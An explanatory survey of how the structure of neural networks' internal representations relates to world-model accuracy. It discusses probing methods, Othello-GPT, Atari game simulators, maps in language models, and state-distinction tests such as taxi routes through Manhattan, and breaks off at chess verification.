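# How the structure of a model's internal representations affects the accuracy of its world model

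## What counts as a world model, a concept and accuracy

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs match the data, such as the next word of a text, the label of a photograph or the next position of a planet. The network computes its output through layers of intermediate numbers, called activations. The pattern of activations that an input produces is the network's representation of that input. Engineers choose the number and width of the layers, but the representations usually come from training.

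Two networks can give equally good outputs and have very different representations. One may hold something like a map of its subject, while the other holds a collection of special cases that happen to produce the right answers. Researchers in several branches of machine learning ask whether this difference affects how accurately a network models the world, especially in situations its training data did not cover. The idea of an internal model is older than machine learning. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the psychologist Kenneth Craik argued in 1943 that intelligence involves building an internal model of reality and using it to predict events before acting.

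### World models

Researchers use "world model" in different and sometimes incompatible ways. In an example from *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a computer-vision researcher judges a world model by how realistic its generated frames look, while a specialist in reinforcement learning (training by reward) asks whether it improves performance on a task. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) offer an experimentally testable definition that concerns the network's internals.

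Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an input X, and the network turns the input into commands for the motors, Y. Now cut the network at a middle layer, so that a function f₁ takes the input to the activations Z and a function f₂ takes the activations to the output. The activations contain a world model M, in this case the robot's place on a simplified floor plan, if some simple function g reads M off the activations correctly. "Correctly" means that g gives the same answer as someone who looked at the room itself and marked the robot's place on the plan. If φ₁ stands for that direct description and α for the camera, the condition is

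φ₁(W) = g(f₁(α(W))).

The function g has to be simple because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the robot's position from a raw copy of the camera image, and we would learn nothing about the network from its success. Researchers usually choose a linear function, a weighted sum of activations, which they fit to recorded activations and call a probe.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude the remaining trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and "emergent" if none can compute it directly from the output. Sentiment is not emergent in a network trained to label the sentiment of reviews, because the task requires the network to represent it. A world model is "causal" if the network's output depends on it in a predictable way. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the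 next character of Amazon reviews. It had a single neuron whose activation followed the reviewer's mood. The network wrote positive continuations when that neuron was held at one and negative ones when it was held at zero.

A world model is an internal representation of the state behind the data, and the network must use it to produce its outputs. The state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. Real networks satisfy the equations only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept that a network may use a world model for part of its work and rules of thumb for the rest.

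Other writers define the term more strictly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* requires a belief over possible states, a mechanism for updating it, and a model of how actions change the environment; Li and colleagues leave actions out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, wants a world model to be causal, abstract and efficient to use, and she would also ask whether it supports adaptation to novel situations. These requirements are reasonable, but they settle part of the question by definition. If a representation must generalise well to count as a world model, we can't ask whether a world model helps a network to generalise.

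Li and colleagues also insist that perfect prediction does not establish a world model. A tic-tac-toe program could store every possible sequence of moves in a table, with the resulting board beside each one. It would never make a mistake, but it would compute nothing from the position of the pieces. If two sequences led to the same board, the table would hold two unrelated entries. Correcting an error in one would not change the other, and the table would be useless for a four-by-four board.

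Networks that produce the same outputs can have very different internal representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for a network with two linear layers, where the hidden activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same for every input because the two changes cancel, but the hidden activations can look entirely different. Braun, Grant and Saxe used this freedom, and a similar one over input directions that the task ignores, to pick weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant.

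It has been proved for linear networks that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task, while low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. The proofs don't cover nonlinear networks, but simulations show the same pattern in them. Two trained networks that compute the same function are equally accurate on every input, however they arrange their activations. The arrangement can therefore affect accuracy only during training, by influencing which function a network learns from limited data, or afterwards, when someone changes the weights.

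### Four ways to count concepts

"Concept" is a general word for a distinct thing that a network represents. A claim that one network has more concepts than another can refer to at least four quantities. The differences between them are easier to see in a small invented world with one object that has a colour (red, green or blue), a shape (square, circle or triangle) and a size (small, medium or large).

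*Distinct states.* The object can be in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 joint states. How many of these a model needs to distinguish depends on what there is to predict. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) treats two histories as equivalent when they lead to identical predictions about everything that follows. By this criterion, 9 states would be enough if size never affected anything observable.

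A *factor* is one attribute that can vary, and each of its settings is a *value*. This world has 3 factors and 9 values. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) also describes images as points in a product of factors, but calls a factor a "concept" and its value a "concept value".

*Dimensions used.* A layer may have hundreds of neurons while its activations vary in only a few independent directions. Shai and colleagues count how many principal components (perpendicular directions, ranked by how much variation each accounts for) are needed to cover 95% of the variance. The 95% threshold is a convention, and it can undercount. In their five-factor setting, a joint representation varies in 242 dimensions, but 135 components are enough to reach the threshold.

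*Features in a dictionary.* A feature is a direction or small subspace of activations that represents something in the input. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The researcher sets the dictionary's size, and could describe the invented world with 9 features, one for each value, or with 27, one for each combination. A bigger dictionary therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents more. Through what is called superposition, a network can also store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then overlap.

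When the network cannot observe the object directly, it has to infer the object's state from a series of clues. It then needs probabilities for the possible states, and this set of probabilities is called a belief. A joint representation tracks all 27 combinations of colour, shape and size. The 27 probabilities must sum to one, so any 26 of them determine the last, and the belief takes 26 dimensions. A factored representation tracks each attribute in its own subspace. Colour needs three probabilities that sum to one, which take 2 dimensions. Shape and size also take 2 each, for a total of 6.

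For factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N values, Shai and colleagues give the two totals as

- joint: (d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N) − 1
- factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1).

With ten three-valued factors the joint representation needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored one needs 20.

Factoring a representation to save space sometimes loses information. Suppose the clues establish that the object is either a red square or a blue circle, with even odds. The factored representation stores a probability of one half for each of red, blue, square and circle. Multiplying the probabilities for red and circle gives the red circle a probability of one quarter, though the clues have ruled it out, because the representation has lost the link between colour and shape. Shai and colleagues prove that no information is lost if the factors start out uncorrelated and are conditionally independent, meaning that, given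 the latest observation, each factor's hidden state develops separately from the others.

When that holds, the 6 numbers and the 27 contain the same information, arranged differently. A linear probe for colour will succeed on both, because in the joint representation it can add up the nine probabilities of red objects. A successful probe therefore does not show which arrangement a network has, but counting dimensions can, provided the beliefs vary enough to spread through the space.

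### Four measures of accuracy

The most familiar measure of accuracy is prediction error on new examples of the same kind as the training data. Most published scores measure this error, and training reduces a closely related quantity.

Recovering the true state is a separate matter, and researchers can measure it only where they know that state, often in a simulation. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the behaviour of two simulated agents. They fitted a linear probe to recover the correct belief about each agent's hidden state. By the end of training, the probe accounted for at least 99.2% of the variation in those beliefs.

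Out-of-distribution (OOD) performance is accuracy on test data that differ systematically from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that low training error implies low error on a new distribution only if that distribution is related to the training distribution in some way, and that a theory has to state how they are related.

Adaptation is how well a network takes on a new task or a changed fact when it is trained further. Adaptation and OOD performance both involve something new, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, separates them by access to data. In transfer learning, the network is fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples from the new setting and then tested, whereas in domain generalisation it gets no data from that setting. A good score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the new examples more than what the network already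 represented.

These measures can differ sharply. Uselis and colleagues trained image classifiers that were nearly perfect on familiar combinations of attributes, but on coloured handwritten digits, digit recognition accuracy fell by around 78% when the digits appeared in unfamiliar colours. Braun and colleagues' rearranged networks produce the same output as each other for every input, but noise in the weights can affect them differently. Further training would probably affect them differently too, although training is not the same as noise.

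### Three kinds of out-of-distribution test

The label "out-of-distribution" (OOD) does not specify what has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that changes can occur in starting conditions, observations, the rules by which the environment evolves, and rewards. For questions about internal structure, it helps to distinguish between new combinations, values beyond the training range, and a changed domain.

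Compositional generalisation means correctly handling new combinations of familiar values. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which a network trains on small hearts and large squares, then meets small squares and large hearts. In the invented world, a researcher might withhold large red triangles and train on the other 26 combinations. Two networks could agree on all 26 and disagree on large red triangles. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the general point that, when the environment keeps the same dynamics, a world model's accuracy on the training data does not determine what it will predict for new combinations.

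*Values beyond the training range.* A network might be trained on small and medium objects, then tested on large ones. *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition* (2026) calls this extrapolation and distinguishes it from interpolation, where test values stay inside the training range. Representing size separately from colour does not by itself give the network a rule for sizes it has not seen. Schott and colleagues tested 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models, and found that when one factor's value was outside the training range, the models tended to predict a value inside it, but still predicted the other factors fairly accurately.

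A domain can change after training. Inputs may vary in a way the network never saw in training, as when photographs are blurred. In other cases the correct answer for a given input changes, which *From Approximation to Emergence* calls concept shift. A network might represent colour, shape and size flawlessly and still fail if red objects start to behave as blue ones used to. However it organised what it had learned, it could not have predicted this change, so it is more useful to measure how quickly it adapts.

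### Structure and accuracy can share a cause

If networks with orderly representations turn out to be more accurate, the order might have caused the accuracy, but better data or longer training might equally have caused both.

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a single linear map could take a language model's representation of the subject (France) to its representation of the answer (Paris), and scored each map by how often an edit based on it switched the model's answer to the intended one. This score rose with the number of times subject and answer appeared together in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. In OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data researchers can search, the score also rose with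 the accuracy of the model's answers, with a correlation of 0.74. Earlier studies had found that language models recall frequently mentioned facts better. Frequency could therefore produce both the linear representation and the correct answer, even if neither influenced the other. Merullo and colleagues say they find the two hard to disentangle. For the constellations of stars, however, the model answered 84% of questions correctly although the linear map scored only 44%, so accurate recall does not always need this linear structure.

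Variety in the training data raises the same problem. When Uselis and colleagues trained on a larger share of the possible combinations of factors, the representation became closer to a simple sum of the factors' contributions, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose. Because they controlled the variety, there is good evidence that it caused both changes. It plausibly raised accuracy by making the representation more additive, and they prove that such a structure would be enough under ideal conditions. But they did not change the structure separately, so the experiment does not test this explanation.

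Training time works in a similar way. In the experiment with simulated agents, the probe recovered beliefs better as the network's predictions improved. Ehrlich and colleagues call this evidence only correlational, so they also replaced the network's representation of one agent's state with the representation that a different history would have produced. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to those the new belief implied. The network evidently uses the representation, but this doesn't show whether it would have predicted any worse with the same information arranged differently. Testing that requires comparing networks that have the same data and amount of training and differ only in structure.

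## Reading the state of the world from activations

Researchers have to establish that two networks contain and use the same information before they can compare how the networks arrange it. They usually fit a probe to check that the information is there, then alter the activations to see whether the output changes as it should.

### Fitting a probe and checking it

Suppose a network predicts the next frame of a video game, and we want to know whether its activations contain the ball's horizontal position. We run the network on several thousand frames and record one layer's activations and the ball's true position for each frame. Keeping the network's weights fixed, we fit a probe on most of these frames to predict the position from the activations, then test it on the rest. We repeat this for every layer.

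The commonest linear probe is ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of A holds the activations for one frame, and Y holds the true positions. The second term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training frames. A nonlinear probe is typically a small network with one hidden layer. For a quantity such as position, the usual score is

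R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²,

where yᵢ is a true value, ŷᵢ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. For categories, such as whether a square of a board is empty, researchers report the percentage of correct answers.

A probe's high score may not reflect anything the network learned. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists three other possible sources: the capacity of the probe, the architecture of the network, and information already present in the input. Researchers therefore fit the same probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights, where nothing it recovers can be due to training. Fitting the probe to the raw input shows what it can recover without any network. Shuffling the true values among the frames should reduce the score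 to chance, and if it doesn't, the test is faulty.

### Shifting the activations

Even with these controls, a probe only establishes a correlation. The causal test uses the direction the probe has found:

h′ = h + αw.

Here h is the original activation pattern, w is the probe's weight vector scaled to length one, and α sets the size of the shift. If w represents the ball's position and later layers use it, the next predicted frame should show the ball further to one side.

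Almost any large change to the activations will alter the output, so a test of an edit has to check more than whether the output changes. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit to produce the intended events over the following steps, and compares it with no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. The edit should also leave unrelated information intact. A related test removes the edited direction and checks whether performance falls more than it does when a random direction is removed.

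### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of both stages involves the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can therefore change squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far. The network received each move as one of 60 symbols, one for each square that a player can move to, with no information about the board or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal in only 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29%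 before training. When the training set excluded all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised the games.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly, with an error rate of 20.4% at the best layer, against about 27% for a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on the random network. The researchers concluded that the trained network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

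Whether a linear probe can accurately read the board from Othello-GPT's activations depends on how the discs are labelled. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels reached 99.6% accuracy, while linear probes for black and white stayed near 75%. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and with "mine" and "yours" as labels, the rule for a legal move is the same for both. A direction that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one move and white on the next, so no fixed direction can represent black throughout the game.

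Whether a representation counts as linear depends partly on which variables the researcher thinks of. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that stores the square of a distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation. A probe for the distance itself would find a nonlinear representation. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) presents a method that fits both the probe and the function of the variable it predicts, so the researcher need not choose that function beforehand. In the language model Llama 2, the method looks for functions of a song's or film's release date that the activations encode linearly.

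There is strong causal evidence that the network uses its representation of the board to predict moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took 1,000 positions and adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. Nanda and colleagues used a much simpler edit, adding one vector per layer, and reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10. Both teams counted errors against the altered board, so the low counts show that the predictions changed to match it.

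A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are certainly outside the training distribution, so the later layers evidently work out legal moves from the squares in a way that carries over to unseen arrangements. But the experimenters supplied the board, so this doesn't show that the earlier layers would derive the right board from an unusual list of moves.

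Li, Hopkins and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 games from human championships. The best nonlinear probe of its activations was wrong on 9.4% of squares, and the network's top prediction was an illegal move in 5.17% of positions. The board state was therefore harder to decode from this network than from the first one, and its predictions were less accurate. It also had less than a hundredth of the training data, which could explain both differences.

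Later work extends the result to other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and Qwen, and used an unsupervised method to recover the board with up to 99% accuracy. *MetaOthello* (2026) examined networks trained on more than one version of the rules. Directions fitted on one version steered the network's predictions for another version nearly as well as directions fitted on that other version, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar. Successful steering therefore doesn't prove that the probe has found the one direction the network uses.

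### A board computed from many local rules

A probe can recover the board from Othello-GPT's activations without showing how the network computed it. Researchers who traced that computation neuron by neuron in 2024 found it much less compact than a programmer's version, which would write the capture rule once and apply it in every direction from every square.

One neuron in the second layer responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". A neuron in the first layer blocks this response if B4 is empty. The rule applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The second-layer neuron also fires in some positions where it gives the wrong answer, and later layers then have to correct the mistake. In many games the network's estimate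 for a square went up and down several times in the early layers, as one would expect if it were adding up many unreliable clues.

Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. In three of the later layers alone, neurons that each deal with a single move detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. The researchers' best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

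The architecture may favour this solution. A person following a game updates the board after each move, but a transformer cannot do so in the same way. The finished board is represented only in its later layers, and the early layers have no access to those when they process the next move. The model has to rebuild the board from the list of moves every time, and it's not clear that a shorter method would fit into eight layers.

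The network also seems to have ways of finding legal moves without using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board, and that this happens more often as the game goes on. The probes become less accurate over the same period. Simpler cues may be enough when few empty squares are left. But editing the network's board representation late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use both this representation and simpler cues.

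Othello-GPT therefore represents the board linearly but computes that representation with separate local rules, and on ordinary games it is almost never wrong. The rules could still cause errors in rare positions where they fail to correct one another. They could also make the network harder to retrain, since fixing the rule for A4 would not fix its counterparts elsewhere. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg saw this weakness in their tic-tac-toe table, but the neuron-level study did not test for it. Behavioural tests, which compare a network's predictions after different move sequences that lead to the same board, are better suited to finding such failures.

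### Simulators of video games

Othello is an unusually clean case. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) tested whether networks that work from images also represent their world in readable form, by probing two networks trained to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 codes and uses a transformer to predict the codes that follow. DIAMOND is a diffusion model, which produces a frame by gradually removing noise. Zhang took the true state of 10,000 frames per game from the Atari's memory and fitted linear and nonlinear probes to every layer. The best scores in Breakout were as follows:

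| R² in Breakout | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Network with random weights | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

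We learn very little from the near-perfect results for the paddle and the score, because a linear probe does as well on the raw pixels. The ball is a better test, because probes of the pixels and of the random network both fail on it. In IRIS, however, the component that compresses the frame already reaches 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles movement over time, which a probe of single frames would miss.

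The representations are roughly linear. Nonlinear probes gain at most 0.06 over linear ones in IRIS, and at most 0.03 in either network on Pong. In DIAMOND, the gain for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout is 0.10, and one of the later layers scores −0.27 with a linear probe and 0.91 with a nonlinear one. A network can evidently encode the same information linearly in one layer and nonlinearly in another.

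For the causal test, Zhang shifted the activations of IRIS along the probe's directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The size of the shift correlated with the size of the change at 0.96 or higher. This is much weaker evidence than the Othello edits, because a larger shift in any direction would probably produce a larger change, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also did not check whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. The study covers two simple games and gives causal results only for IRIS, so it is better evidence that the state can be read out than that the networks use it correctly.

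### Maps and dates in language models

A language model's "world" is far larger, and no one can list its complete state. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied only locations and dates in Llama-2 models. They fed in the names of 39,585 places and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. In the largest model, the linear probe reached an R² of 0.911, and a nonlinear probe did little better, at 0.926. Probes also predicted the year of a historical figure's death with an R² of 0.835.

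Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that their probe might produce a passable map that the model does not contain. If the model stored only which country each place is in, the probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre from its training examples. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They defined the error for a place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was, so random predictions would score about 0.5. Leaving countries out raised the average error from 0.071 to 0.164. The left-out countries tended to appear in the right direction but at the wrong distance, which Gurnee and Tegmark consider weak evidence that the model contains a real map.

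The result looks less impressive beside a control in *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), which replaced the model's activations with static word vectors. These give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to appear near. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place's name gave an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, against 0.88 to 0.91 for Llama-2. Most of the language model's advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Every representation was poor at ordering places within a country or people within a century. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which avoid confusion between places or people with the same name, predicted year of death as well as the smallest Llama-2 model did.

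*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proposes that such maps arise from simple correlations between words in the training text, with proofs for word-embedding models and experiments suggesting that the predictions carry over to larger models. The maps can still be accurate, because nearby places share languages, institutions and weather, and a network can learn geography from the traces these leave in text. But Barenholtz's results suggest that the map is coarse, and that much of it needs no computation beyond looking up the words.

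### Information that the network does not use

Several recent studies of language models find a gap between what a probe can read from the activations and what the model answers. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested subject control, the grammatical relation that determines who is to leave in "Anna promised Ben to leave". In a model with 14 billion parameters, the probe was always right, while the model answered correctly 79.2% of the time. *FactoryBench* (2026) gave sensor readings from industrial machines to Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A linear probe detected faults with 83% accuracy, and a control ruled out memorisation by the probe. The model's own answers were much less accurate and were biased towards reporting a fault.

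In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) varied how much a model used information without changing how well that information could be read from its activations. They arranged the names of fruits on a grid that the model never saw, and gave the model a list of fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given one. A few pairs of fruits in the prompt showed what "right" meant. Some prompts also contained up to 32 worked demonstrations, each with the fruits arranged differently.

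Demonstrations improved the accuracy of all three Qwen3 models on all five kinds of grid. The probe's ability to tell which fruits were neighbours hardly changed, but the information moved to different directions in the activations. Probes fitted to activations recorded with demonstrations therefore failed on those recorded without them. When Matsutani and colleagues erased the grid information, it did more damage, relative to erasing random directions, with demonstrations than without. This means the network relied more on the grid information when given demonstrations, even though it represented the grid about equally well without them.

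This result comes close to showing that where a model represents information affects its accuracy, since the weights were identical and the amount of readable information was about the same. But the demonstrations also made the task clearer, which could have improved the answers whether or not the representation moved. Separating the two explanations would require moving the representation directly without changing the prompt.

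### Unread dimensions and rare inputs

A probe also reads only part of what a network represents. In Othello-GPT, telling "mine", "yours" and "empty" apart takes two dimensions per square, so all 64 squares account for at most 128 of the 512 dimensions in a layer. The probe's accuracy does not measure how the other dimensions are organised. Comparing scores for different properties does not show how much each one shapes the representation either, because, as *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out, a high score shows only that the information is available.

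Averages can also hide errors. If errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy per square would mean that only about 77% of boards were correct on all 64 squares. In fact, errors are more common late in the game. Gurnee and Tegmark's world map included only fairly well-known places, because they had removed any place whose Wikipedia article had fewer than 5,000 views in three years. The largest model's R² fell from 0.911 on the world map to 0.359 on a separate set of mostly obscure locations in New York City, such as schools, churches and bridges.

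## Telling the right states apart

A network can represent too few states or too many. If it merges two situations that differ, it makes the same predictions for both, and some will eventually be wrong for one of them. If it splits one situation into several states, it has to learn the same facts separately for each, and it may learn them for some but not others. Probes can miss these errors, because a probe may recover the correct state even when the network's predictions still depend on the history that led to it. A more direct test is to compare the network's predictions after different histories.

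### When two histories lead to the same state

Computer scientists have had an exact definition of "the same state" since the 1950s, when John Myhill and Anil Nerode worked out how many states a simple rule-governed system needs. Take a car park with three spaces, empty at the start of the day. An attendant writes "in" when a car arrives and "out" when one leaves. A record is valid if no car arrives when the car park is full and none leaves when it is empty. Two records are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. If L is the set of valid records, s₁ and s₂ are equivalent when, for every continuation x,

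s₁x is in L if and only if s₂x is in L.

The records "in" and "in, in, out" are equivalent because both leave one car in the car park, so the same events can follow. The records "in" and "in, in" are not equivalent, because two more cars can arrive after "in" but only one more after "in, in". Telling them apart requires looking two events ahead, since the next event could be an arrival or a departure in either case. The valid records fall into four classes, for zero, one, two and three cars, and the invalid records form a fifth.

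A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one state to another as each symbol arrives. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise the valid records exactly when the number of classes is finite, and the smallest one that does so has one state for each class. The car park therefore has a correct number of states. A model that used the same state for one car and two cars would still be right about the next event after "in" and after "in, in". If another car then arrived, the model's state would not show whether the car park was full.

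Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model whose next-step predictions are always exactly right has recovered the automaton, but nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less. Their example is a version of Connect-4 in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random, without any information about the board, proposes a legal move in more than 99% of states.

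### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. They count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every step a probability above a threshold, 1% in their main tests.

The compression test checks whether the model treats a single state as if it were several. The experimenter picks a state and two histories that lead to it, such as "in" and "in, in, out", then samples 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of zero. Thirty samples may miss a disagreement, so the published scores are upper limits.

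The distinction test checks whether the model merges different states. It takes two histories that lead to different states and examines the continuations that separate them, which are valid after one history but not the other. For example, "in, in" separates one car from two. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that also separate the histories according to the model. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that truly separate the histories.

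A model can pass the compression test and fail the distinction test. The random Connect-4 program accepts every move in every position, so it never treats two histories differently. It therefore gets a perfect compression score but zero distinction recall.

Both tests use only the model's outputs. A complete lookup table, like the one for tic-tac-toe, would score perfectly, so the scores don't show how a model represents the states internally.

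### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides, using a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave the start, the destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained a transformer on each of three sets of routes to predict the next direction. The first set contained 2.9 million examples of shortest routes. The second contained 31 million examples of routes that were shortest after random changes to the length of each street, which imitated traffic. The third contained 91 million random walks.

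The transformers appeared to know the city. Between 96% and 99% of their routes were valid for pairs of start and destination that they had not seen in training, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. The new tests gave a different picture:

| Training data | Legal next turn | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
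|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks told different states apart almost perfectly, but for half of the states, the continuations it accepted depended on the route taken to get there. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the route made no difference, and the network's compression score was 100%.

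Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their algorithm added a false street only when a generated route required it. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have to pass above others. About 20% of the routes were invalid, since the start and destination pairs came from a different distribution from the training pairs. To check whether scattered errors could explain the result, they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

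The random-walk network also handled detours better than the shortest-route network. At each step, with a fixed probability, the experimenters replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and at 10% it fell to 8%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns, and 74% when they replaced three quarters.

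Vafa and colleagues attribute the fragility to incoherent world models. The results fit that explanation, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The random-walk network had far more parameters than the shortest-route network and trained on about 30 times as many examples. Its training data also included wandering routes, which a network trained on shortest routes doesn't encounter until someone forces a detour. If the scores do explain the result, merging appears to have done more harm than splitting, because the random-walk network handled detours well despite a compression score of only 0.50, but three networks are too few to establish that.

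### Othello and seating puzzles

The two Othello networks trained by Li, Hopkins and colleagues differed even more sharply. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. When 10% of their moves were replaced with other legal moves, the random-game network still finished 97% of games without an illegal move, compared with 5% for the championship network.

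The random-game network computes its board from a large collection of overlapping local rules, but this redundancy did almost no damage on these tests. A network can evidently use many overlapping rules to reach a state and still make the same predictions each time it reaches that state, at least with plenty of varied training data.

Networks trained on expert games or shortest routes can score low even if they represent which moves are legal. Their training rewards giving a low probability to legal moves that no expert would play, and the 1% threshold then counts those moves as rejected.

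Vafa and colleagues also gave large language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements still consistent with the clues so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues allowed only one arrangement, but scored only 0.21 for compression and 0.56 for distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the best compression score of the eight models, 0.53. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

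This compression test is sensitive to ordinary mistakes. The experimenters described the same state with two sets of clues and, for each set, asked whether each of five further statements was possible. A model failed if any of its five pairs of answers disagreed. Suppose a model identified the right state every time but gave wrong answers at random 10% of the time. The two answers in a pair would disagree 18% of the time, and all five pairs would agree only 37% of the time. A low score shows that a model is inconsistent, but some of the inconsistency could come from mistakes in reasoning.

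### Adversarial tests on chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the probability threshold is arbitrary, so they test only the model's top prediction. They call a model sound if its top prediction is valid after every valid sequence that can be continued. A single counterexample proves a model unsound, so the task is to find one efficiently.

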